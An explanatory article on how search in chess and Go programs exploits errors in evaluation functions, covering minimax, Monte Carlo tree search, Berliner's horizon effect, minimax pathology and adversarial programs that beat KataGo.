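# How search exploits errors in an evaluation function, from the horizon effect to adversarial Go programs

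## How does a game program choose a move?

A chess or Go program chooses its moves using a search and an evaluation function (evaluator for short). The search plays out possible continuations, and the evaluator scores the positions it reaches without looking further ahead. The evaluator may be a formula written by a programmer or a neural network trained on games. Either way, the score only approximates the position's true value, which is what the position is worth if both sides play correctly from there.

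Since the search picks the move that leads to the best score, it tends to choose moves that lead to positions the evaluator overrates. Hans Berliner described one form of this problem in chess programs in 1973 and named it the horizon effect. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudges. Understanding these failures requires knowing how the search works, where the scores come from, and a few rules of Go.

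### The game tree and minimax

Chess and Go involve no chance, and both players see the whole board, so every position is either a win for one side or a draw with perfect play. One way to work out which is to list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of the game. This produces the game tree. A ply is one move by one player, so a five-ply search looks five single moves ahead. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel introduced the term in 1959.

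Minimax is the procedure for choosing the best move from such a tree. If high scores favour White and low scores favour Black, a position with Black to move is worth the lowest score Black can reach from it, and a position with White to move is worth the highest score White can reach. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which set the pattern for most early chess programs, illustrates this with a two-ply tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. White's moves score +1, −7 and −6. The table uses these scores and adds six invented ones for Black's other replies.

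| White's move | Score after Black's 1st reply | After the 2nd reply | After the 3rd reply | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +9 | −7 |
| C | −6 | 0 | +3 | −6 |

White plays A. The +9 in row B is the highest score in the table, but it does not affect the choice because Black will not make the reply that leads to it.

White's choice would be perfect if these nine positions were finished games, but in real chess the positions a program looks ahead to are unfinished except near the end of the game. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the two sides can play one move each in roughly a thousand ways, and a game of 40 moves each in about 10¹²⁰ ways. A machine that examined one of these games every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Go has even more possible states, about 10¹⁷²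 by an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite, compared with Shannon's rough estimate of 10⁴³ for chess.

The search has to stop before the end of the game. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, describes the standard arrangement, in which the program searches to a fixed depth and treats the evaluator's score for each position there as the result of the game. Programmers have found ways to search deeper. The main one, alpha-beta pruning, skips branches that provably cannot change the answer. In a six-ply search with 35 moves in each position, full minimax scores about 1.8 billion positions at the final depth. Alpha-beta gets the same answer from about 86,000 if it always examines the best move first. Even with pruning, the program still has to stop somewhere and use the evaluator's scores there without checking them.

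### Where the score comes from

Shannon's paper also contains a sample evaluator for chess. Write ΔQ for the number of White's queens minus the number of Black's, and do the same for kings (K), rooks (R), bishops (B), knights (N), pawns (P) and the other quantities below. The formula then comes to:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − ½(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + further terms

The terms from ΔK to ΔP count material. A queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, while the king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. D, S and I count weak pawns (doubled, backward and isolated), and M counts the legal moves available, or mobility. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough estimates, and he warned that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity", since some position will contradict any of them.

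Stockfish, which won the main computer chess championship in 2016, still used this design, scoring a position as a weighted sum of hand-made features, but with many more of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then presented AlphaZero, which had no such formula and lost none of its 100 games against that version of Stockfish. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), every strong chess program before AlphaZero had relied on alpha-beta search with chess-specific rules of thumb.

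AlphaZero evaluates positions with a single neural network that has two outputs, called here the value network and the policy network. The value network estimates the result to expect from a position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, in effect a guess at how promising the move is. Training starts from random settings. The program plays against itself, choosing each move by search. After each game, it adjusts the value output towards the actual result and the policy output towards the moves that the search favoured. The improved network then plays the next games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess this way and 21 million of Go. KataGo follows the same plan with much less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports 4.2 million games over 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

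A learned evaluator is much better than Shannon's formula, but its mistakes are much harder to find. Anyone can read the formula and think of a position where it fails, but nobody can do this by reading a network's millions of weights. The network has also learned only from the kinds of position that arise when the program plays itself. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and remove them through training. The exploits that remain are ones that two copies of the program rarely use against each other.

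### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero and KataGo do not search every move to a fixed depth. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree by one position at a time and puts most of its effort into moves that look good. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average score of all the positions examined so far beneath that move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.
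- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N is the number of steps that have already passed through this position to any of its moves, and n is the number that took this particular move.
- c is a constant that sets how much the second term counts. KataGo's training run used 1.1.

When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, has the network score it, updates the averages along the path, and starts the next walk. Each of these rounds is called a visit, and a Go program's search effort is usually measured in visits per move. AlphaZero used 800 in training. In matches, after searching, it plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, which may be based on only two or three positions.

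Suppose a position has had 100 visits, with scores running from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The favourite has Q = 0.50, P = 0.60 and 79 visits, so the formula gives 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58. A second move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.30 and 19 visits gets 0.45 + 0.17 = 0.62. A third move with Q = 0.30, P = 0.10 and only 2 visits gets 0.30 + 0.37 = 0.67, so it receives the next visit. If that visit leaves its average score near 0.30, its total drops to about 0.58 and the search returns to the second move. The second term shrinks quickly as a rarely visited move gets more visits, and after that its total depends mainly on its average score.

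If the policy network gives a move a very low probability, however, the search may not try it for a very long time, even if the move is strong. At P = 0.001, the bonus for an untried move is about 0.01 after 100 visits, and it takes some 33,000 visits to reach 0.2. The network can therefore mislead the search both by giving a position the wrong score and by keeping the search away from the move that would expose the error.

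Monte Carlo tree search also differs from minimax in how it uses frontier scores. Minimax passes a single score up to the top and discards the rest, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages them. Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search works well with a neural network because averaging over a large part of the tree tends to cancel the network's stray errors, while alpha-beta search would carry the biggest of them to the top. They ran no experiment to isolate this effect. Most visits go to the moves that score best, so those moves dominate the average, and the result gets closer to minimax as the number of visits increases.

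### The rules of Go that the attacks depend on

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Placed stones do not move. The empty points directly above, below, left and right of a stone are its liberties, so a lone stone in the middle of the board has four. Stones of the same colour that connect along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the whole group, however large, and removes it from the board, and a single capture can decide the game.

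A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it by any sequence of moves. Groups usually live by enclosing two separate empty points. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed on either one has no liberties and captures nothing while the other is open. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even if it is still on the board. Many groups are neither alive nor dead for most of a game. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two such points, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and a player who miscounts can lose the group.

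A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that computer programs commonly use, each side gets a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty point that only its stones surround, and White gets extra points, typically 7.5, for moving second. Human players agree on which groups are dead and remove them before counting. Programs mostly play under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board more or less as it stands, so a dead enemy stone left on the board can spoil the territory around it. A program that passes too early can therefore lose a game that a human referee would have awarded to it.

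### Random errors and blind spots

Every evaluator for chess or Go scores some positions wrongly, and how well a search can correct these errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the value network's scores are typically off by 0.2, too high in some positions and too low in others, and the errors are independent. Averaging over 400 positions reduces the error to about 0.01 (0.2 divided by the square root of 400). But if all 400 positions share a feature that makes the network score them 0.2 too high, the average is also 0.2 too high, and 40,000 visits to similar positions will not improve it. To correct the error, the search has to reach positions that the network scores accurately or the end of the game. A class of positions that the evaluator systematically scores wrongly is called a blind spot.

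Shannon's formula has an obvious blind spot. Midway through any exchange of queens, when White has captured and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine points ahead. Shannon proposed applying it only to quiet positions, the idea behind what programmers later named quiescence search. The blind spot that let an adversarial program beat KataGo was harder to guess, and nobody is known to have exploited it in the roughly three years before that attack.

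A program's search can lead it into positions that its evaluator overrates. Suppose that, in the two-ply table, the evaluator scores Black's first reply to move B at +8 instead of its true value of −7. The lowest score in row B is now +2, which beats the +1 of move A, so the program plays B. A player choosing among the three moves at random would play B one time in three, but the search plays it every time because of the error. Most errors do not have this effect. For example, scoring the +9 at +30 would not change the program's choice. If the evaluator underrates a position, the program may miss a better move, but it does not walk into the position it misjudged. To exploit the error in row B, Black only has to find the right reply after the program plays B.

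An opponent can also steer the game toward positions that the program overrates. Wang and colleagues train a program only to beat another in this way, calling the first the adversary and the second the victim. The victim's search is poorly suited to anticipating this because it in effect assumes an opponent that relies on the same evaluator, which the adversary does not. When the search considers the opponent's replies, it concentrates its visits on the ones that score worst for the victim. A reply that leads to an overrated position scores well for the victim, so it looks like a blunder and gets few visits.

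Shannon foresaw in 1950 that a machine that always makes the same move in the same position will lose again to anyone who repeats the moves that beat it. He proposed that the machine choose at random between moves of nearly equal score. That stops an opponent who has memorised one winning game. It does much less against an opponent who aims for a whole class of misjudged positions, because the moves that lead to them may all have the same inflated score, in which case the machine just picks one of those moves at random.

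## What is the horizon effect?

The horizon effect is a failure of programs that search to a limited depth. When such a program faces a loss it cannot prevent, it often gives up a pawn or a piece to postpone the loss. The loss then comes just after the last position the search reaches, so the score doesn't include it.

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world correspondence chess champion, introduced the term "horizon effect" in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and analysed the effect further in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). Berliner lists earlier cases of the problem going back to Christopher Strachey in 1952, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* page quotes a programmer who in 1971 called what seems to be the same problem the "ostrich effect".

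Berliner traced the error to the combination of the evaluator and the rule for stopping the search. If the evaluator were always right, it would not matter where the search stopped. Since it is not, an event affects the evaluation only if it shows in the position where the search ends. In one of Berliner's simplest examples, White takes a defended rook with the queen because a one-ply search stops before Black recaptures. This resembles the half-finished queen exchange that misleads Shannon's formula.

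Most programs of the time partly defended against this with quiescence search, which grew out of Shannon's proposal. When the main search reaches its final depth, the program continues to examine moves, usually only captures, until no capture is worth making. The side to move can accept the current score instead if every capture would leave it worse off. This extra search is enough to detect the loss of the queen.

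The main search considers quiet moves but the quiescence search ignores them, so a threat that depends on a quiet move counts only before the final depth. A line of play that shifts the threat across that depth gets a better score than it deserves, and the program tends to choose it.

### The trapped bishop

In Berliner's main example, a black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. (The letter gives the column, from a to h, and the number gives the row, counted from White's side.) The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then attacks it again by advancing a pawn from c5 to c4, and this time it cannot escape. White does best to give up the bishop for a pawn. The program searches three plies and then plays out captures.

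*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives the moves in modern notation. The table adds material scores, which use Shannon's piece values and are relative to the balance at the start.

| Moves | Score from the search | Material after the bishop falls |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop to b3, pawn to c4, bishop takes c4 (then pawn takes bishop) | −2 | −2 |
| Pawn to e5, pawn takes bishop on a4, pawn takes knight on f6 | 0 | 0 |
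| Pawn to e5, pawn takes e5, bishop to b3 | −1 | −3 |

If White retreats the bishop at once, Black's advance to c4 comes on the second ply, inside the main search. The search correctly scores this line as −2, a bishop lost for a pawn.

The program also examines the pawn move to e5, which attacks Black's knight on f6. If Black ignores this and takes the bishop, White takes the knight, which Friedel counts as an even trade. Black does better to take the pawn on e5. White then retreats the bishop to b3, which is the third ply. From here the search considers only captures, so it misses Black's pawn advance to c4, which wins the bishop. It therefore scores the line as −1 for the lost pawn. Since −1 is better than −2, White plays the pawn to e5. When Black later advances to c4, White still loses the bishop for a pawn and is three points down instead of two.

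On the next turn Black has taken on e5, the bishop is still under attack, and the search now reaches two plies further into the game. Retreating to b3 no longer works, because the advance to c4 comes within three plies. But White can take the black bishop on d7 with a rook, Black's knight recaptures, and White then retreats to b3 on the third ply. Giving up a rook for a bishop loses two points. On Shannon's values that is the same as losing the bishop for a pawn, so the choice would depend on the smaller terms of the evaluator. Berliner, who counts the bishop as lost for nothing, expected a program to give up the rook. Black then plays c4 anyway, and White has lost five points when it could have lost only two. Berliner had watched programs continue like this for five or six consecutive moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

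### Why the search finds these moves

Limited search depth explains why a program overlooks a threat, but not why it gives up a rook to delay a threat beyond that depth. Writing down what the search compares helps explain the sacrifice.

Suppose White is bound to lose material worth L at ply k of a D-ply search, but can play diversions first. Each diversion gives up material worth d and forces a reply, which delays the loss by two plies, so after m diversions the loss comes at ply k + 2m. Once k + 2m is greater than D, the search no longer reaches the loss and scores the line at −md. Accepting the loss at once scores −L, so the program delays whenever md is less than L. The true value of delaying is −(L + md), which is md worse than accepting the loss at once.

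If a program can delay the loss of a knight by giving up a pawn, it compares −1 with −3 and gives up the pawn. It still loses the knight later, so its total loss is 4. On the next turn it makes the same comparison again, without counting the pawn it has already lost. In *Re: What is horizon effect?* (2006), Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote Cray Blitz, the 1983 world computer chess champion, gives an example from the old tournaments. A program that had apparently won a piece kept giving up pawns to avoid returning it. It eventually ran out of pawns to give up and lost the piece as well, turning an even trade into a lost game.

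Minimax picks these diversions just as it picked the overrated move B in the two-ply table. As long as they don't sacrifice too much, they score best, because they are the only moves whose scores don't include the loss. Hyatt makes a similar point in objecting to the idea that the effect happens just because the search is too shallow.

A deeper search can miss the same loss if there are enough diversions to fill the extra plies. Marsland gives a position, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which a white bishop in the corner attacks Black's queen along a diagonal. The queen cannot leave the diagonal because Black's king is behind it. Black can block the diagonal with four pawns, one after another, and the bishop takes each of them, which fills eight plies. It is then Black's turn, the queen is still on the board, and the quiescence search allows Black to accept the current score. An eight-ply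 search can therefore score the position as though Black had lost four pawns but saved the queen.

A human opponent who knew about the effect could provoke it. In 1983 Friedel tested the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, on a position where White could take a knight in the corner but would then lose to Black's pawns. Playing White, he instead moved his king away to a square from which it could still return to take the knight. The computer could have won simply by bringing its king forward, but its search showed that White would then take the knight. It gave up a pawn, which pushed the capture beyond the depth of its search, and two moves later it gave up a second pawn for the same reason. Without those pawns Black could no longer win, so White could take the knight and draw. The UC Irvine lecture notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe the effect as once an easy way to win games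 against computers.

### Taking a gain too early

Berliner called postponing a loss the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive horizon effect, in which the program goes after a gain too soon. He thought earlier writers had largely overlooked this second form.

In his first example of this, a white knight would stand well on the central square e5, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. A five-ply search that starts with the knight move finds the pawn's reply and rejects the move. But if White first trades a pawn and then a rook, the two exchanges take up four plies and the knight reaches e5 on the fifth, where the search stops and gives White full credit for it. White therefore makes the pawn trade, which it cannot take back. After Black replies, the next search finds that the knight cannot stay on e5. The mechanism is the same as in the trapped-bishop example, except that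 here the search counts a false gain instead of missing a loss.

In another of Berliner's examples, the program misses a better plan even though the evaluator overrates nothing. White has a pawn two steps from promotion. If White advances it at once, Black has to give up a knight for it, which leaves White with a bishop and knight against a bare king, a notoriously difficult win. White could instead make two preparatory bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, and then promote the pawn without allowing Black to trade the knight for it. A three-ply search chooses the immediate advance, which wins a knight for a pawn, because the promotion lies too far ahead to count. Berliner accepted that the tree search was not to blame in this case and that even a five-ply search could not be expected to find the right plan. The program lacked the knowledge that a pawn certain to promote can wait.

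His third example falls between the two. White can open a column with a pawn trade and put a rook on it by the third ply, and the evaluator gives a bonus for controlling an open column. Black contests the column on the next move, so most of the bonus is undeserved. White would have done better to move the rook to the column before trading pawns, since Black could not have stopped the trade.

### What each repair fixes and leaves

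Quiescence search deals with exchanges that the main search leaves half finished, but it misses quiet threats like the pawn advance to c4. In 1991, Marsland found that the usual versions were poor at handling threats of checkmate and forks, in which one piece attacks two others. A program can include more kinds of move, such as checks and moves by pawns about to promote, but each addition takes a lot of computation because the program runs a quiescence search at a very large number of positions.

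As another safeguard, Richard Greenblatt's 1967 chess program extended each new best line it found by two plies to see whether the improvement lasted. In the trapped-bishop example, this brings the advance to c4 back into the search. Berliner objected that the method works only against threats that take one move to carry out, so a two-move threat still goes unnoticed. He concluded that moving the horizon further away was not an adequate answer.

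Later programs extended the search for particular kinds of move. According to Hyatt, the most common diversions are checks and captures, because the opponent usually has to answer them. A player who is about to lose a queen can give one check after another until the search runs out of plies. A check extension adds a ply for each check. A check and its reply then use up only one ply, so hiding the same loss takes twice as many checks. Recapture extensions do much the same for a capture and the capture that answers it. Neither extension applies to White's pawn move to e5 or to the four blocking pawns.

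With singular extensions, if one move in a position scores much better than all the others, the program treats it as forced and searches it more deeply. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu introduced the method in the late 1980s in *Singular Extensions: Adding Selectivity to Brute-Force Searching*. It can follow a long series of forced replies even if none is a check or a recapture. It does not help when the opponent has two good answers to a diversion, because neither stands out. The program also has to spend time on the alternatives to find out that a move is singular.

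These extensions partly do the same job. Beal and Smith (1995) tested several of them, alone and in combination, by counting how many positions the search examined on a fixed set of test positions. Singular extensions helped a great deal when they were the only addition to a fixed-depth search, but they made results worse when the search already had check extensions, recaptures and null moves (a shortcut that lets one side pass to test whether a line is worth pursuing). This result covers only search effort on one test set, so it does not show whether a program with all of them would win more games.

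Berliner suggested another approach, in which the program would keep a description of every threat it met in the main search and check for those threats again before accepting a score. In the forum thread *Horizon effect*, the engine programmer H. G. Muller proposes a simpler version. Once the search has found a threat, the program assumes that a small sacrifice has not removed it, unless the search is deep enough to show otherwise. Muller reasons that a sacrifice picked more or less at random is unlikely to solve the problem. He had not tested whether the change made a program stronger.

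Programmers have also disagreed about how much effort the problem deserves. In a 1998 exchange that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes, Hyatt said programmers could do little about it except make their programs faster. Amir Ban, another chess programmer, replied that horizon effects usually limit a program's strength more than its search depth does, and that searching deeper is a poor way to reduce them.

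### Berliner's demand that every term be settled

In 1973, programs used quiescence search to settle only the material count. Berliner thought this was too narrow, because the evaluator adds up many other terms and any of them may be about to change. He said a program scores a term prematurely if one side can force a noticeable change in it without a compensating change in another term. For instance, before penalising a bishop for being stuck behind its own pawns, the program should find out whether the bishop can get free.

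Berliner's clearest example is an endgame in which White has one pawn that Black can no longer catch, and Black has three pawns that are far from promotion. All four are passed pawns, meaning that no enemy pawn can block or capture them on the way. White will have a new queen long before Black does, whoever moves first, even though Black is two points ahead if you count pawns. Berliner was sure that every program of the day would refuse a draw when playing Black, and that only a very weak human would offer one when playing White.

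A program could settle this position without search by comparing the white pawn's distance from the last row with the black king's. If Black's pawns stood three squares further forward, this comparison would no longer be enough, because one of them might promote first and the program would have to search the race move by move. The race involves no captures, so a quiescence search limited to captures stops at once and returns the wrong score.

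Berliner concluded that no fixed search depth could be right, and that a program should search each line until every term in its evaluator has settled. He accepted that the program would need some practical limit on time or depth, which would leave some error, but he expected this error to be far smaller than the errors the horizon effect caused.

The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Berliner estimated that his approach needed at least ten times as much work on each position, so computers of the time could examine only about 5,000 positions per move. To look 14 plies ahead within that limit, the program could follow fewer than two moves on average from each position, while the best programs of the day followed five or six. His program CAPS-II was a first step and handled only the tactical side of chess. It searched ten plies deep, compared with five for other programs, and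 solved some deep problems that they could not. Berliner said it did not play a good complete game.

### The prediction about master-level chess

Berliner also claimed in his 1973 paper that the most successful programs could not be extended to play at master level. In his thesis, he said more generally that a program that discovers everything by searching, and whose computation therefore grows exponentially with depth, would never reach that level.

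One reason was that Greenblatt's program had reached a rating just below the median for human tournament players, and no program had done clearly better in the following five years. Berliner also judged from his own experience that a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once in a game, whereas programs could manage about five. Each additional two plies multiplied the time by about 20, so going from five plies to 14 would take roughly 700,000 times as much computing. The horizon effect seemed to make matters worse, since a deeper search of the same kind would still score unsettled positions.

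A program proved him wrong about ten years later. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built with special hardware for handling and evaluating positions, earned a US Master rating in 1983. It had already beaten Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that searched only selected moves, in a play-off for the 1980 world computer championship. Marsland considered that result perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of chess knowledge.

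Deep Thought went much further. A group at Carnegie Mellon that included the inventors of singular extensions built it, and it could examine about 700,000 positions a second. In 1989 it won the fund's next prize for reaching a rating of 2500, at which a human player may reasonably hope to become a grandmaster. Anantharaman (1991) gives its rating against human opponents as 2551. By then Berliner had changed course himself. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he led the development of HiTech from 1985, using custom chips to generate moves quickly, and in 1988 published an article announcing it as the first computer to become a senior master.

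The programs that disproved the prediction had faster hardware and better extensions than those of 1973, but they did not meet Berliner's condition that every term be settled before scoring. Two years after Deep Thought's prize, Marsland wrote that all chess programs still showed the horizon effect. Hyatt said the same in 2006, but added that the effect was much harder to notice because programs now searched so deeply.

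## Does searching deeper make play better?

Belle and Deep Thought became strong largely by searching deeper, despite the horizon effect. Around the time of Belle, several researchers tried to explain mathematically why deeper search helps, but their models implied that it should hurt. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), a summary of his doctoral thesis from the year before, described an infinite class of game trees in which deeper minimax search makes the choice of move increasingly random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Beal independently compared an evaluator's own scores with the scores that minimax passes up from deeper positions. To his disappointment, the passed-up scores were slightly less reliable. Nau called the phenomenon pathology, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl analysed it further a few years later.

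### How minimax can multiply errors

In a game without draws where every position offers two moves, a position is won if the player to move can force a win, and lost otherwise. So a won position has at least one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, while both moves from a lost position leave the opponent in a won position.

Suppose the results at the bottom of the tree are independent and the share of positions won for the player to move, w, is the same at every level. A position is lost when both positions below it are won for the opponent, so 1 − w = w², which gives w ≈ 0.618. With any other share at the bottom, the same player has a forced win in nearly every tall tree, so there is little to study.

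The evaluator scores a won position as lost with probability a, and a lost position as won with probability b. Both probabilities start at 10%, and errors in different positions are independent. Minimax then uses the scores of each pair of positions to score the position one ply above them.

- Below a lost position are two won ones. Minimax scores the lost position correctly only if both of the scores below are right, which has probability (1 − a)². The new b is therefore 1 − (1 − a)², or 19%.
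- Below a won position there is exactly one lost position in 76.4% of cases, and there are two in the other 23.6%. (The chances before dividing by 0.618 are 2 × 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.472 and 0.382² = 0.146.) Minimax misses the win only if both scores below say that the opponent is winning. If one position is lost and one is won, the evaluator has to get the first wrong and the second right, which has probability b(1 − a). If both are lost, it has to get both wrong, which has probability b². The new a is therefore 0.764·b(1 − a) + 0.236·b², or 7.1%.

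The overall error is 0.618a + 0.382b, which has risen from 10% to 11.7%. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table. The last column is the chance that a program using these scores picks the right move when only one of the two moves wins. This chance is 1 − (a + b)/2 if the program breaks ties at random.

| Plies passed up | a | b | Overall error | Chance of the right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
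| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 19.0% | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 13.7% | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 26.6% | 16.0% | 82.0% |

While the errors are small, after each ply the new b is about twice the old a, and the new a is about 0.764 times the old b. Both errors therefore grow by a factor of about 1.53 every two plies. If this continues long enough, all positions at a given level get the same score and the program has to choose at random. Nau proved a theorem of this kind for a family of regular trees, and it holds for almost every evaluator whose errors are independent and equally likely at all depths.

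### Pearl's board-splitting game

Real evaluators may be more accurate towards the end of a game, and pathology might then disappear. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) tested this with a game that Pearl had invented for studying the efficiency of search. The board is a grid with a random 1 or 0 in each square. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, then the other does the same horizontally, and so on until one square remains. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins.

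Nau's evaluator counts the 1s on the remaining board, a sensible rule that becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. When only one of the two moves won, a one-ply search picked it 59% of the time with 15 moves left and 95% with three left. Searching deeper still made the choice worse in the longer games.

Nau then changed only how the board is filled. In what he called the incremental game, every move in the tree has a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square contains a 1 if the values on the path to it sum to more than zero. Two positions that follow from the same position share most of their path, so they tend to be about equally strong. The table shows the chance of choosing the right move with 14 moves left. The figures for Pearl's game are exact, and those for the incremental game come from 3,200 simulated games.

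| Search depth in plies | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

A 12-ply search of Pearl's game does no better than tossing a coin. A search one ply deeper reaches positions with only two squares left, where counting the 1s shows who wins.

Deeper search is more likely to hurt play when players have more options per move. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, simulated versions of both games in which a player cuts the board into more than two pieces. In Pearl's game with six moves left, searching four plies instead of one raised accuracy from 80.9% to 83.3% with two pieces per cut, but lowered it from 63.7% to 57.7% with five. In the incremental game with five pieces, accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.9%. Nau attributes the drop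 in Pearl's game to ties, because a player with many options will usually find at least one that the evaluator gives its top score, so more and more moves end up with the same score.

He also tried replacing minimax with a rule that treats each score as an independent probability of winning and combines the probabilities. The rule removed the pathology from Pearl's game and chose the right move clearly more often than minimax, but over 3,200 complete games it won only slightly more often than a minimax player.

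### What an extra ply was worth in chess

Ken Thompson measured the effect of depth in the late 1970s by having two copies of Belle play each other in series of twenty games. The copies were identical except that one searched a ply deeper, for example four plies against three. According to the encyclopedia entry *Belle (chess machine)*, each extra ply added about 250 rating points, and the improvement levelled off above a rating of about 2,000. On chess's Elo scale, a player rated 250 points above an opponent should score about 81% of the points in their games.

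The programmer Monroe Newborn had suggested a rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points to its rating. Searching one ply deeper took about 5.5 times as long, or nearly two and a half doublings, so his rule predicted a gain of almost 250 points per ply. Thompson's ratings fitted the rule between four and six plies but rose more slowly than it predicted at greater depths.

Later estimates are lower. The blog post *the new chess world champion* (2014) estimates that doubling the speed gains about 30 points, compared with the 50 that people assumed ten years earlier. In the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*, an engine author estimates about 50 points for an extra ply, but programs now search more selectively, so an extra ply takes much less additional time than it used to, often less than a doubling. The gain also depends on the evaluator. Berliner compared HiTech with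 LoTech, a version without most of HiTech's chess knowledge, and found that the two followed very different curves as speed increased.

These are all cases of diminishing returns, which are much milder than pathology. In a pathological game, the deeper copy of Belle would have lost its matches. However, two copies of a program rarely exploit a blind spot they share, as with self-play in Go. Belle also did well against people, scoring 8.5 out of 12 at the 1983 US Open, but its opponents there were not looking for its blind spots either.

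### Why chess is different from the models

The most common explanation is that positions close together in a real game tree tend to have similar values. A chess move usually changes the position only a little, so a strong position mostly leads to other strong positions. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko report in *Search Versus Knowledge* that Beal himself reached this conclusion in 1982, as did Bratko and Gams.

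In the two-move tree, similar values help because a player with two winning moves misses the win only if the evaluator misjudges both. In the extreme case, the two positions below any position are always both won or both lost. The new a is then b², while the new b is still 1 − (1 − a)². If half of all positions are won, an error of 10% stays at 10% after one ply but falls to about 3% after two and 0.3% after four. But both moves always have the same result in this case, so it makes no difference which one the program picks. Real games lie somewhere in between.

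Pearl thought that chess was too far from that extreme. One bad move can ruin almost any position, so neighbouring positions are not similar enough to remove the pathology. His own explanation was that chess is full of traps, meaning lines that end early. A search that reaches checkmate does not need the evaluator, and positions just before the mate also get reliable scores. Deeper searches find more of these positions. In the models, every line has the same length and no score is certain until the last plies. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, cites the mathematical result behind this. The pathology disappears if each position in a pathological tree has a high enough chance of ending the game.

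A third explanation needs neither similar neighbours nor traps. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2006), in *Is real-valued minimax pathological?*, replaced wins and losses with values on a continuous scale and added random noise to get the evaluator's scores. Deeper search then gave better results. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, explains that each move changes the value by a limited amount, so positions near a balanced one are also close to balanced. Clearly won and clearly lost positions appear further down, and the same amount of noise rarely makes the evaluator mistake one for the other. With noise of one pawn, for example, an evaluator picks the wrong side about 31% of the time when the true advantage is half a pawn, but only about once in 700 times when it is three pawns. The error in telling wins from losses therefore falls with depth, and in this model it falls fast enough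 to offset the growth in error that Beal had found.

The scale of scores has to be fine enough to avoid the pathology. When Luštrek allowed only a few different scores, the pathology came back, because each round of minimax discards very high and very low values until only two are left. This happens faster when each position has more moves, which fits Nau's results with boards cut into five pieces.

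The idea that evaluators get better towards the end of the game is less convincing. In the two-move tree, small errors would have to shrink by about a fifth with each ply to keep deeper search from increasing them. Nau reports that Pearl found a stricter requirement for one class of games and a wide range of evaluators, with the error having to fall by more than half with each ply. Nau's evaluator for Pearl's game became much more accurate towards the end, but the pathology still occurred. Chess evaluators of that time were also notoriously inaccurate in the endgame.

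In *The Reason for the Benefits of Minimax Search*, Scheucher and Kaindl (1989) added to their models the distinction between quiet and unsettled positions that quiescence search uses. In simulations, these models behaved much like real programs, especially with a strict definition of a quiet position. This suggests that older models may have made minimax look bad partly because they applied the evaluator to unsettled positions, which chess programmers avoid doing.

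Each of these properties can remove the pathology from an artificial game. Chess has all of them to some degree, so results from artificial games don't establish which one matters most in chess.

### A test with a real endgame

Sadikov and his colleagues tested minimax on the endgame of king and rook against king. This endgame is simple enough for a database to give the exact number of moves to checkmate in each of its 28,056 positions, not counting symmetrical duplicates. They added random errors of a chosen size to these numbers and used the results as the evaluation function. They then searched up to 32 plies deep and compared the scores minimax passed up the tree with the correct ones.

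The endgame has graded scores, similar neighbouring positions and many chances to blunder, since White can lose the rook within two moves. Even so, searching deeper reduced the scores' typical distance from the correct value only slightly or not at all when the errors were small, and increased it when they were larger.

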